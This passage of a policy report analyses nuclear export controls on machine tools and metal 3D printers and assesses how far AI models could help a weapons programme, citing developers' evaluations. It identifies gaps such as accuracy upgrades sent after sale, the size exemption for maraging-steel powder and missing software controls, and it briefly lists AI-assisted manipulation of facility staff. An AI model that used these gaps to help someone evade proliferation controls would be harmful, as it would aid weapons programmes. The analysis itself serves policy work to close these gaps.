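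Substituting the new standard in the old entry without adjusting the limits would change which machines need licences. The Czech State Office for Nuclear Safety's draft *Decree amending Decree No 376/2016 on dual-use items in the nuclear area* (2025) keeps the NSG's limits of 6 and 4 µm but applies the 2014 edition to lathes and milling machines. Its main grinding limit still refers to the 1988 edition. Suppose the milling model that averaged 6.06 µm has an *s* of 0.3 µm. Then 6*s* contributes 1.8 µm of that figure, and the range of the machine's average deviations contributes the other 4.26 µm. Replacing 6*s* with 4*s* lowers the total to 5.46 µm, so the unchanged machine would now need a licence.

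To harmonise the entries properly, governments would first need makers to measure a broad sample of models both ways. They could then look for a repeatability limit that covers most of the machines the NSG now controls, though the new limit would add or release some machines. A limit of 0.9 µm would add Lathe B and release Lathe C, while 1.2 µm would cover all three lathes. Governments would also have to decide whether a five-axis machine should still need a licence whatever its accuracy, and how long makers could keep using stated figures from the old test. A maker that has kept its raw readings could recalculate some figures without testing again if the original test followed a cycle that both standards allow.

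China belongs to the NSG but not to Wassenaar, so a text that Wassenaar's members agree on would still need China's consent in the NSG. If the centrifuge corrections are any guide, the negotiation would take years. A quicker option would be for the NSG to keep its present quantity, move to the 2014 edition and lower the limit slightly to offset the narrower band. In the example, a limit of 5.4 µm would leave the milling model uncontrolled, as it is now. Members would need measurements from many models to choose the actual limit.

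### Control software and upgrades after sale

The NSG lists some of the software that runs machine tools. Entry 1.D.2 covers software specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use a listed machine. Entry 1.D.3 covers software that lets electronic devices act as a numerical control unit for five or more coordinated axes, whether the exporter ships it separately or already installed. This entry exempts software that manufacturers of machines or control units design to run unlisted machines.

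Another exemption matters more for AI. Entry 1.D.2 does not cover part-programming software, which turns a design into the instructions a machine follows but does not run the machine. An AI system that plans tool paths would normally fall within that exemption. The NSG also does not control software that anyone can obtain and pass on, so a free control program for five-axis machines needs no licence.

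Software can also make a machine more accurate after delivery. In error compensation, a technician measures the systematic errors along each axis and loads a table of corrections into the control unit. If the slide always stops 3 µm beyond a mark, the unit aims 3 µm short of it. Researchers have begun to use machine learning to predict such errors. Compensation can improve Lathe B's accuracy from 7.2 µm to perhaps 3.2 µm, close to Lathe A's. It does little to reduce scatter, so the repeatability stays at 0.8 µm. Wassenaar's repeatability measure is therefore harder to get around with a later upgrade, and it already covers Lathe B when the machine leaves the factory.

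The NSG's two provisions on compensation do not quite match. Entry 1.B.2 refers to accuracy "with all compensations available", but the test conditions require the maker to fit "any mechanical, electronic, or software compensation to be exported with the machine". Compensation that the maker offers as a later option would seem to count under the first provision but not under the second.

Suppose the maker exports the machine with an accuracy of 7.2 µm, without a licence, and sends the correction table six months later. Entry 1.D.2 covers software for using a listed machine, but this machine was not on the list when it shipped. A bare table of corrections may not be software, because the NSG defines software as programs. It could count as technical data, but the NSG controls technical data only when it relates to a listed item. The position is clearer for a machine that was listed from the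 start. The original licence covers only essential software and bug fixes that do not improve the machine's performance, so a listed program that makes it more accurate needs separate approval.

The NSG already addresses this kind of upgrade for other goods. Its list covers software and encryption keys "specially designed to enhance or release the performance characteristics" of certain frequency changers (power supplies that set a motor's speed) and high-speed cameras. A supplier therefore cannot ship a frequency changer with its performance locked below the threshold and email the key later. The machine-tool section has no equivalent entry.

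Hardware upgrades raise a similar problem. A buyer can fit a four-axis milling machine with a compound rotary table, which adds two coordinated rotary axes, or with a tilting spindle. Wassenaar lists both attachments separately, but the NSG does not. The NSG's general notes say that exporters should not defeat the controls by shipping component parts, but add that governments are still looking for a workable definition of a component part. In countries that apply both regimes' lists, the Wassenaar entry covers part of this gap.

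### Locks that disable a moved machine

Some builders, including the Japanese-German group DMG Mori, fit machines with a device that detects when someone moves them. The control unit then keeps the machine from running until the builder unlocks it, usually after checking the new location. These locks partly make up for the lack of inspection after delivery, although the NSG's guidelines do not require them.

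A relocation lock helps most when a front company buys a machine to resell it. The new owner must either ask the builder for help, which reveals the move, or find someone able to replace the controls. The lock does not stop a buyer who keeps the machine at the declared address and makes illicit parts on it. It also works only if the builder stays in business and asks questions before unlocking a machine. Many older machines on the second-hand market have no lock. Honest buyers are affected too, because a factory that rearranges its floor may have to stop production until an engineer arrives.

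Governments could require a lock as a condition of licensing machines that are already on the list. This would not need a new threshold or NSG consensus, because the guidelines let each supplier add its own conditions. Locks would be less useful as a substitute for licensing, since someone still has to decide whether the first buyer should have the machine.

### Machines from other suppliers

A threshold works only if a buyer refused by one government cannot get a similar machine elsewhere. Most of the main producing countries belong to the NSG. China, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain and Switzerland were among the governments that jointly notified the IAEA of changes to the dual-use list in 2019. Taiwan, another large exporter, is outside the group but has its own controls.

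China makes and buys more machine tools than any other country. As an NSG member, it has agreed to the same control-list entry as Germany and Japan, so Chinese production does not formally count as foreign availability. Whether it does in practice depends on how Chinese officials classify machines and handle doubtful buyers. The NSG does not publish the five-machine averages that makers submit, so outsiders cannot use them to count how many Chinese models are more accurate than 6 µm.

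Production totals do not show how many machine tools meet the accuracy thresholds. MTDCNC's *Italian Machine Tool Industry Eyes Modest Recovery in 2025 After Difficult Year* (2025), citing the trade association Ucimu, reports that Italy ranked fifth in the world for production and fourth for exports. Italian output fell by 16.9 per cent in 2024 to €6.3 billion, and deliveries to Italian customers fell by nearly 40 per cent. These figures include robots and automation systems, and they do not separate simple lathes from five-axis grinders. The fall in domestic deliveries suggests why export licensing is a sensitive subject for makers, who depend more on foreign buyers when sales at home fall sharply.

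Removing machine tools from the control list because they are too widely available would require evidence that suppliers outside the controls sell comparable machines, with test results under the same standard and the service and spare parts that keep them accurate. The case may be stronger for less accurate five-axis machines than for more accurate ones, since adding a rotary axis is easier than holding every linear axis to a few micrometres. The size of a country's machine-tool industry is not enough to establish the case for either type.

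### Tightening, loosening or replacing the limits

An early amendment published by the IAEA clarified and changed the detailed specifications in the machine-tool entry, and the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.7/Part 2* (2006) announced new text for milling and grinding machines. Members could change the entry again in several ways.

Governments could tighten the controls by raising the limit for lathes and milling machines from 6 to 8 µm, which would bring less accurate machines onto the list. Makers already have to keep accuracy figures current for models between 6 and 8 µm, so governments could find out in advance which models the change would affect. But they would need evidence that these machines make a major contribution to a weapons programme, and the extra licensing would mostly affect ordinary manufacturers.

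A British sanctions schedule, *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, goes much further, covering numerically controlled machines with an accuracy of 30 µm or better on any linear axis. That makes sense for sanctions, where the government wants to deny a particular country a whole class of equipment. Applying the same threshold to exports to every country would swamp licensing officers with routine sales.

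The most plausible way to loosen the entry would be to control five-axis machines only if they meet an accuracy threshold, rather than controlling all of them. Wassenaar already combines the number of axes with a repeatability limit, and the NSG could do the same with a fairly generous accuracy limit, such as 15 µm. The risk is that the accuracy of a machine's linear axes is a poor guide to how well it cuts with all five axes moving. ISO's method tests one axis at a time and does not apply when several move together, so a machine could have accurate linear axes and a poor tilting table, or the reverse. Members would need data from cutting tests before they could choose a limit with any confidence.

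The technical case for replacing accuracy with repeatability is stronger, because buyers cannot easily improve repeatability with software. A repeatability limit would also let exporters use the same test for both regimes. However, the change would require a long negotiation and have some unwelcome effects on borderline machines, such as releasing machines like Lathe C from control if members simply copied Wassenaar's 0.9 µm limit.

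Members would do better to start with the gap in the upgrade controls. They could adapt the existing wording on frequency changers to cover software, correction data and keys that bring an unlisted machine tool within entry 1.B.2. They could also state that optional compensation counts towards a machine's accuracy even if the maker does not ship it with the machine. Neither change would require a new limit or test, and both would affect most exporters only when they sold an upgrade.

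## Metal 3D printing and the gap in the nuclear lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) machine-tool entry, 1.B.2, covers machines that work by "removing or cutting" material. A metal 3D printer instead melts powder or wire and builds a part up in layers, a process called additive manufacturing. Entry 1.B.2 therefore does not apply to a printer, regardless of its accuracy or number of axes.

The gap for the printer itself is smaller than it looks, because a demanding metal part needs other equipment after printing, and much of that equipment is on the dual-use list. The gap is wider for metal powders, and the digital files that specify what to print are the hardest to police.

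### From digital file to finished part

An engineer starts with a three-dimensional computer model of the part. Slicing software turns the model into a build file by dividing it into layers and adding instructions for the machine, such as the laser's path, power and speed, and the position of temporary supports. These settings directly affect the quality of the part, according to Grand-Clément and Reinertsen's *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (2026), a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). A good build file therefore contains some of the know-how that a machinist once supplied by hand.

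Industry mostly prints metal in one of two ways. In powder bed fusion, a blade spreads a layer of powder a few hundredths of a millimetre thick over a plate, and a laser or electron beam melts the powder in the shape of the part's cross-section. The plate drops by the thickness of one layer and the cycle repeats. At 0.05 mm per layer, a part 100 mm tall takes 2,000 layers. In directed energy deposition, a moving head feeds powder or wire into a small pool of molten metal. This method is coarser, but it can build larger parts and repair worn ones.

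*Advanced Machines, Monitoring, and Control for Additive Manufacturing*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes laser powder bed fusion as making functional metal parts from digital designs "in a single process". Demanding parts need several more processes after printing. Heat treatment relieves the stresses that printing leaves in the metal. A technician cuts the part from the build plate and removes the supports. A hot isostatic press, which squeezes the part from all sides with hot gas, can close pores inside it. Printed dimensions are typically accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre, so any surface that must be accurate to a few micrometres still has to be finished on a conventional machine tool. Inspectors then measure the part and may X-ray it.

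### Where quality fails

A machinist usually starts with a block of metal that its supplier has already tested. A printer forms the metal and the shape together, so a printing error can weaken the part from within. Too little heat leaves gaps between layers where the powder hasn't melted, while too much can trap bubbles of gas. Repeated heating and cooling can warp or crack the part. Results also vary between powder batches and between machines, even with the same build file. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen report that metal parts are especially prone to this variability, which makes hard-to-detect defects more likely.

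Hidden defects matter more when the user needs more parts. Suppose one printed part in a hundred has a serious flaw that inspection misses. A workshop that needs ten parts has about a 90 per cent chance of getting no flawed ones (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), while a plant that needs a thousand should expect about ten. Enrichment plants use large numbers of centrifuges, and a part that breaks at high speed can wreck the machine around it, so hidden defects are a bigger problem when printing centrifuge parts than when printing a few tools or spares.

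Manufacturers try to reduce the variation by monitoring the molten metal as they print. Sensors can record its temperature and shape, and a closed-loop system uses those readings to adjust the printer during the build. At a National Academies workshop, Tahany El-Wardany of the United Technologies Research Center said that repeatability was one of the main difficulties in printing and that machine designers still needed closed-loop monitoring.

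### What the dual-use list still catches

The NSG's July 2023 text is probably still a good guide to the entries on metals and machine tools, because the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* shows no changes to either.

Some machines now on sale both print and mill. The note on combined machines in entry 1.B.2 does not mention printing, but the milling function still counts, so a hybrid machine whose cutter works with two contouring rotary axes needs a licence like any other five-axis mill. It is less clear whether a machine needs one if only the printing head uses all five axes and the cutter uses just three. The NSG counts coordinated motions "between the workpiece and a tool" but does not say whether a nozzle that deposits metal is a tool, so two governments could reasonably classify the same machine differently.

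A five-axis printer may also use the same kind of control unit as a milling machine, so its control software could need a licence under entry 1.D.3 even if the printer does not. However, that entry's exemption for unlisted machines would often apply.

The metals entries leave a larger gap, because the NSG defined several of them by the size or shape of the metal.

| Material | Main conditions in the NSG list | Is the powder covered? | Is a printed part covered? |
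|---|---|---|---|
| Maraging steel (a very strong, tough steel) | Strength of 1,950 MPa or more; exempt if every dimension is 75 mm or less | No, if officials measure the grains | Yes, if any dimension exceeds 75 mm |
| High-strength aluminium and titanium alloys | Tubes or solid cylinders more than 75 mm across | No | Only in those shapes |
| Nickel | Powder at least 99% pure, with a mean particle size below 10 µm | Yes, if it is that pure and fine | Only if it is porous metal made from such powder |
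| Beryllium; zirconium with very little hafnium | Almost any form | Yes | Yes |

The NSG's entry for beryllium covers powder, but its entries for maraging steel, aluminium and titanium do not. The nickel entry covers some powder, but not the coarser grades and the alloys less than 99 per cent pure that printers mostly use. The Stanley Center's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report on an April 2018 workshop of European and American specialists in Berlin, therefore suggests too broadly that controls on materials generally apply whether or not the material is a powder.

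Printing can make a large part from powder, but the 75 mm exemption for maraging steel presumably rests on the idea that nobody can turn small pieces into a large part. An exporter needs a licence for a thick bar of the steel but, on this reading, not for the same alloy as powder. The buyer can then print an object that would have needed a licence if exported whole.

Several machines used before or after printing remain on the list. They include plasma atomisation furnaces of 50 kW or more, which make powder, and isostatic presses that reach 69 MPa in a chamber more than 152 mm across. The list also covers three-axis measuring machines with a maximum error of (1.7 + L/800) µm or less, where L is the measured length in millimetres, or 2.2 µm at 400 mm. Electron-beam melting furnaces are listed only from 50 kW, far above the few kilowatts an electron-beam printer normally uses. A buyer with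 an unlisted printer may still need licensed equipment to turn its output into precise, dependable parts.

The same entries cover printed and machined parts. A mandrel designed to form centrifuge rotors needs a licence whether the maker cut it or printed it. The build file for that mandrel is also controlled, because the NSG's definition of technology includes specific information needed to produce a listed item. Settings that make an alloy print well are harder to classify. If the settings let a buyer make maraging steel in pieces longer than 75 mm, an official could argue that they were production technology for a listed material. A printer manufacturer would probably reply that they were ordinary operating instructions.

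Printers and powders that no list entry covers can be controlled only through a catch-all. The NSG's catch-all refers only to a "nuclear explosive activity", whereas its rules for listed goods also cover fuel-cycle work outside safeguards. If a buyer wanted a printer for an enrichment plant outside safeguards, officials relying on the NSG's catch-all wording would have to connect the plant to a weapon. National catch-all laws can be broader.

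### How much printing would help a weapons programme

In *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015), the political scientists Kroenig and Volpe warned that a government could obtain build files electronically and print controlled parts domestically, making its weapons programme easier to supply and harder to detect. Christopher was more cautious in *3D Printing: A Challenge to Nuclear Export Controls* (2015), arguing that printing posed a real problem for controls but offered no ready short cut to a weapon. Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, was more sceptical still. In *Is Three-dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool?* (2017), he doubted that printing offered a weapons programme much that established methods did not.

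Participants in the Stanley Center workshop were closer to Kelley's view. They judged the nuclear risk low and found that, for most of the parts researchers had studied, printing did not compete with conventional methods on cost, speed, safety or performance. Printed centrifuge components seemed feasible, but it was unclear whether they would perform well enough, and printing them in quantity was expensive. Printing was already competitive for rocket engines and some shaped explosives, so the participants considered missile controls more urgent than nuclear ones. One participant said that developing a new printed metal part could take several years of research.

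Kroenig and Volpe mainly asked whether 3D printing could get around export controls, while the sceptics asked whether a government would choose printing. Recent evidence gives each side some support.

The sceptics' doubts about the parts themselves have held up well. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, who interviewed 13 specialists between November 2025 and February 2026, found that armed forces print components and spares far more than complete weapons. They report that people able to design and finish advanced parts are in short supply and that printing is still slower than casting for mass production. They studied conventional arms, so their findings are only indirect evidence about nuclear programmes. They also caution that public sources show what printers can make but not how widely anyone uses them. The lack of a public case of a state printing parts for a nuclear weapon is weaker evidence,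 since a state with a secret programme would not disclose one.

The sceptics' argument about cost is weaker. An airline rejects a part that it cannot certify, but a government under sanctions may accept high costs and many rejects if it cannot buy the part abroad. Wartime users have already accepted lower standards. Ukrainian forces have printed drone parts, bomb casings and spares, and armed groups in Myanmar have printed small arms, munitions and some structural parts for drones. However, the failure of one of these items can have fairly minor consequences, so a government that tolerates a broken drone bracket would still have good reason to be stricter about a centrifuge rotor.

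Kroenig and Volpe's predictions about files look more accurate. UNIDIR (2026), reporting on a meeting of specialists that February, identifies electronic and other intangible transfers as the "most acute governance gap" in additive manufacturing. Companies can break export rules by sharing build files across borders in the normal course of business. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen cite a recent enforcement case in which a printing company sent technical data to several countries without permission. The route that Kroenig and Volpe described exists, though neither source shows that such files have helped a nuclear programme.

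The skill barrier may also be falling. Participants in the UNIDIR meeting said AI was making materials, machines and software easier to use, though the published account does not measure the effect. In 2018, one participant in the Berlin workshop listed quality control during printing and a 90 per cent fall in the price of integrated controls among the industry's ten-year goals. Manufacturers now sell printers with built-in monitoring, and several governments have made closed-loop control the basis of an export restriction. Governments should not assume that the sceptics' assessment, which was right for the printers of 2018, will hold for those of 2030.

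### Entry 2B510, clause by clause

The restriction is entry 2B510, which Britain and the EU added to their lists without agreement in the multilateral regimes. The entry in the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) covers equipment designed to print metal or metal-alloy parts, and specially designed components for it. A printer needs a licence only if it meets all four of the entry's conditions.

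Clause (a) requires a laser, an electron beam or an electric arc to fuse the metal. This leaves out binder jetting, in which the printer glues powder together and a furnace later fuses it.

Clause (b) requires a controlled atmosphere, either inert gas or a vacuum of 100 Pa or less, about a thousandth of normal air pressure. Hot metal reacts with air, so most serious metal printers using these heat sources meet this requirement. An arc printer in an open workshop, with shielding gas only around the nozzle, is a doubtful case because the entry does not specify how much of the machine must contain the gas.

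Clause (c) is about sensors. The printer must have at least one of the following:

- a camera with a peak response above 380 nm and up to 14,000 nm, a range that runs from visible light to thermal infrared;
- a pyrometer (a device that measures temperature from emitted light) designed for temperatures above 1,000°C;
- a radiometer or spectrometer with a peak response above 380 nm and up to 3,000 nm.

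The sensor must also either share the laser's optical path or sit on the heat source, and its field of view must follow the source as it moves. A camera fixed to the chamber roof that films the whole powder bed does not count. This wording may exclude many electron-beam powder printers, even though clause (a) names electron beams. In those machines, magnetic coils steer the beam while the gun stays still, so a camera on the gun does not follow the spot being melted. An electron-beam machine that moves the whole gun could meet the condition more easily.

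Clause (d) requires a closed-loop system that uses readings from those sensors to change the heat source, the build path or other settings during the build. The entry does not cover a printer that only records the readings for later inspection. Additive Manufacturing Media's *Additive Industries Adds In-Process Quality Monitoring to MetalFab LPBF Systems* reports that a manufacturer is adding a partner's monitoring system to its powder-bed printers. Monitoring alone would not bring those printers under 2B510.

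A machine described in the University of North Texas' *Industrial Metal 3D Printer* shows how hard classification can be. It melts wire with a laser in an inert chamber, has process sensors, and automatically regulates the laser power and wire feed. It clearly meets clauses (a) and (b). To check the other two, an official would have to find out where the sensors sit and whether their readings control the laser, and a sales brochure may not be enough to establish this. If the system responded only to resistance in the wire feed, the printer would not need a licence under 2B510.

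The entry has no threshold for accuracy, laser power, build size or alloy. A small research printer with closed-loop control may therefore need a licence when a large factory printer without it does not. According to the Stanley Center, governments had proposed limits based on printable materials, the number and strength of lasers, the size of the build chamber and the temperature around the part, but the regimes had not agreed on any. That history helps explain the choice of closed-loop control, which at least relates directly to repeatability, the main weakness of printed metal.

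Feedback is a better indicator of whether a machine can produce parts reliably in quantity than of whether it can make a small secret batch. A programme that needs ten parts could print thirty on a machine without feedback, inspect them all and discard the bad ones. Entry 2B510 would not cover the purchase of that machine.

The software controls also leave a gap. Britain controls software specially designed to develop or produce these printers, but its entry for software used to run equipment leaves out 2B510. Its technology controls likewise cover know-how for developing and producing the printers, but not for operating them. New Zealand has a matching control, and MFAT's *New Zealand Strategic Goods List (NZSGL) 2025 Explanatory Statement of Amendments* (2025) also describes its software and technology provisions as covering development and production. A maker could deliver a printer with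 suitable sensors but no feedback control, then add that control through a software update. The printer would not have met clause (d) when it shipped, and the update looks like operating software. Governments that left a similar gap for machine tools have repeated it for these printers.

The entry may tighten the control on some other software. Britain exempts five-axis control software designed for items outside the materials-processing category. A printer that meets 2B510 is inside that category, so its five-axis software may lose the exemption.

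### Printers, powders, build files and finished parts

Governments could place the control at any of four points in the process. Each gives a licensing officer something different to examine.

| Point of control | What an officer could check | Legitimate trade affected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printers | Heat source, chamber, sensors and feedback system; the buyer and site | Aerospace firms, implant makers, universities | One machine can make both harmless and sensitive parts |
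| Powders | Alloy, grain size, and quantity compared with the stated work | Mould makers, turbine and implant manufacturers | The same powder has many uses |
| Build files | Shape, material, settings and recipient | Daily exchanges among designers, print shops and customers | Customs officers never see the transfer |
| Finished parts | Dimensions, alloy, drawings and customer | Little beyond what existing entries cover | Nothing crosses a border if the buyer prints at home |

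A printer is the easiest of these to track after delivery, because it is large, expensive and needs servicing. Participants in the Berlin workshop discussed satellite-positioning "kill switches" that would disable a printer if someone moved it, much like the relocation locks on some machine tools. But even an honest end-use statement for a printer can become outdated in an afternoon, because switching to a different part may require little more than a new file and a suitable powder. A five-axis mill also makes many different parts, but switching between them usually involves new tools and fixtures.

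Buyers must keep ordering powder as they use it up, which gives officials a pattern of purchases to examine. If a mould maker with one small printer orders enough maraging steel for ten, the exporter has a reason to ask questions. The NSG could bring these sales under export controls by stating that the 75 mm exemption does not apply to powder. Much of the burden would fall on mould makers, who commonly print tools from this steel, but governments could limit it by requiring licences only above a minimum quantity or by offering a general licence for regular customers. In 2025 the EU added an entry for powders of refractory metals (metals with very high melting points) and high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in substantial amounts, but that entry does not correct the exemption for maraging steel.

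Build files are the most sensitive point and the least practical one for routine licensing. A file may not name the part, so an official may have to reconstruct the shape from the instructions, identify the material and compare the result with the lists. Companies may also store files on foreign servers or let subcontractors open them from abroad, sometimes without realising that an export rule might apply. Requiring a licence for every file would overwhelm industry and government. It makes more sense to judge each file by the part it describes, as the NSG already does, and to concentrate on companies that design sensitive parts. Specialists at the UNIDIR meeting recommended auditable records of each build and closer oversight where a failure or misuse would have serious consequences. These records would help honest companies show what they printed, but a smuggler could avoid keeping them.

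Finished parts offer the clearest evidence because an inspector can measure them, test the alloy and compare them with an existing list entry. Controls on finished parts fail when the buyer owns a printer, but not every buyer will. Service bureaus print parts to order from customers' files, and the Stanley Center warned that a buyer could use one to obtain a controlled part without the bureau recognising it. Because the bureau has the file, the powder and the finished part, and knows where the part is going, it is well placed to stop a suspicious order if its staff know which shapes and materials should prompt a call to the licensing authority.

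## What AI could add to a weapons programme

AI could reduce the number of specialists a weapons programme needs to design parts, run the machine tools and metal printers that make them, and buy the materials. Most of the concern is about large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text and can answer questions, write software and now work through long tasks with little supervision. Their developers publish much more about biological weapons than about nuclear ones, and the most thorough tests of the models for nuclear risks took place in classified facilities.

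### Knowledge, engineering, production and procurement

The basic science of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old, and much of it is public. A WIRED article excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* called making them "a precise science and a solved problem". A newcomer still has to find the science in textbooks, patents and papers from several fields, and work out which of it is right. A language model can gather this material, explain it and answer follow-up questions. It helps less with tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers pick up through practice and rarely write down.

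AI can also do some of the engineering, such as writing and correcting software, setting up computer simulations and suggesting design changes. But a simulation can be only as accurate as the measurements it is based on, and governments that have tested nuclear weapons keep their best measurements classified.

AI can plan the path of a cutting tool, predict a machine's errors or adjust a 3D printer during a build. A workshop that used AI in these ways might need fewer experienced machinists and reject fewer parts. It would still need the machines, so controls on listed equipment would still matter.

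A weapons programme's purchasing office could use AI to search suppliers' catalogues, write enquiries in many languages and keep track of hundreds of orders. Honest companies do the same. Licensing and customs officers can use similar tools to look for suspicious orders.

In a commentary for CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, Sohail argues that AI research tools and shared cloud platforms are spreading sensitive nuclear knowledge in ways that controls on physical goods cannot catch. The argument is plausible, but Sohail gives no data on how much knowledge has spread or whether it has helped anyone.

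### What AI does not supply

Better advice from AI can prevent mistakes, but it cannot produce the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. A government that wants to make its own material must build and run enrichment plants, or reactors and reprocessing plants. That takes special materials, reliable power, a trained workforce and years of construction.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new weapons programme would take ten years, including three years of desk work that AI could speed up. Doubling the speed of that work would cut the total to 8.5 years (7 + 3 ÷ 2). Even if AI did the work instantly, the programme would still take seven years. If the designers work while builders finish the enrichment plant, faster design might save no time.

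AI would save more time if engineering mistakes cause much of the delay in those seven years. Suppose failed equipment, unsuitable purchases and slow fault-finding account for four of the seven. If AI halved that delay as well, the programme would take 6.5 years. Much of the disagreement about AI is about how much delay these problems cause and how far AI could reduce it.

Libya bought centrifuge parts and weapon drawings from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it had no operating enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Libya had money and documents but a weak industrial base and too few experienced engineers. An AI adviser might have helped those engineers find faults, but it could not have given the country an industrial workforce.

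AI might help a weapons programme avoid detection by letting it consult fewer foreign experts, which would reduce the risk of leaks. It would not hide a construction site, a series of unusual purchases or nuclear material missing from a declared facility. Queries to a model that runs on a company's servers also create records that the company can examine.

### Established programmes, new programmes and armed groups

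| | What it usually has | Where AI could help most | What still holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with an existing weapons programme | Nuclear material, plants, specialists and past data | Faster design, simulation and manufacture | Production capacity and the need to prove that new designs work |
| State starting a programme | Money, universities and some industry | Filling gaps in expertise, finding faults, organising purchases | Producing material and building plants without being caught |
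| Non-state group | A few people and little equipment | Gathering information and planning | No realistic way to produce material, so it must steal or buy it |

The clearest public evidence of a benefit comes from the United States, which already has everything else a weapons programme needs. In 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. The NNSA reported that the project went from design to flight testing much faster and at lower cost. The project produced a test vehicle rather than a warhead, and the announcement does not separate AI's contribution from that of supercomputers and 3D printing.

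Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reports that it has made Claude available to 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory. The figure does not show what they have achieved with Claude, and many of the laboratory's scientists do not work on weapons.

For non-state groups, the best public source is Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). The forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Specialists there considered two outcomes the most serious: theft of material usable in a nuclear device, and sabotage that releases radiation. They named three ways AI might help an attacker:

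- combining scattered public information to find weaknesses in a facility;
- planning an attack on several layers of security;
- deceiving or manipulating staff.

They expected AI to speed up existing threats more than create new ones, and identified the main bottleneck as access to nuclear material rather than knowledge.

That conclusion is strongest for groups that would have to steal material. A government that can build a plant to produce material does not need to steal it, and AI might help its engineers build one. The organisers also excluded weapons development because studying it would have required classified information. The workshops therefore offer little evidence about new state programmes, which are the main target of nuclear export controls.

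### What developers have tested

Developers usually ask how much "uplift" a model provides, meaning help beyond what the user could get from other sources. One of the more detailed public nuclear tests appears in OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 (a safety report published with the model). It included 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, covering subjects relevant to non-proliferation. On these, the version of o1 with safety measures outperformed the older GPT-4o by 20 per cent. Another 87 questions required expert or tacit knowledge, connections between fields and extra calculations.

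OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It said it had used no classified information, so it could not properly assess some steps, and that a full evaluation would require the US Department of Energy's involvement. Multiple-choice questions also cannot show whether a model could help a team through years of engineering. Models have improved so much since o1 that the finding is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

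Many developers group nuclear risks with others under the heading "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear", or CBRN, but the heading doesn't reliably indicate which risks they tested. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes four automated benchmarks for CBRN weapons. One has 1,273 questions on biology, another has 408 on chemistry, and the other two test biological research skills. The automated scores therefore provide almost no information about nuclear engineering, though Amazon also used studies of human users.

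Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks in one category, and the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists CBRN information as one of four risk domains. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' tests, lists one set of evaluations as covering nuclear and radiological capabilities as well as biological and chemical ones. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards meant to make the model refuse requests that lower the barriers to CBRN weapons, but such safeguards do not measure how much the model could help someone who got around them.

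Anthropic's public testing has moved away from nuclear weapons. In March 2025, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The contents list of its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still included a CBRN heading. Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The four priority risks in its *Risk Report* (2026) are known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research.

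Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a long section on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear weapons. Its discussion of automated research lists weapons development, along with energy, robotics and AI, as a field where very fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic also describes chemical and biological protections for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The trade publication Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a "High" rating for biological and chemical risk.

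The criteria in Anthropic's risk report may explain why it omits nuclear weapons. The company gives priority to threats that are both severe and highly likely, and in which AI plays a clear role beyond that of other technologies. It gives less weight to attacks that have been rare in the past. Nuclear weapons easily meet the criterion for severity, but a company that regards obtaining fissile material as the main obstacle could reasonably rank them lower on the other criteria. This reasoning applies better to terrorist groups than to the state programmes covered by Anthropic's 2025 threshold.

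Independent researchers have mostly studied other questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave models 151 policy scenarios, including 25 on proliferation and 25 on non-proliferation. The choices varied by model and subject. These results matter to governments that ask AI for policy advice, but the benchmark does not measure whether a model can help an engineer.

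### Indirect evidence from biology

The biological tests are a useful comparison because they cover long projects rather than single questions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rate how much it helped, from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no more help than a textbook or a simple web search, and 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.

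Reviewers found the model very strong at logistics and at summarising research. They also found that it made optimistic plans, presented guesses as figures and made errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors. Such an error could waste months in an enrichment plant, so a model with these weaknesses would help experienced engineers more than beginners.

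Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview provides similar evidence. Biology PhD graduates used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan they produced had critical flaws, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic described the model as a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities".

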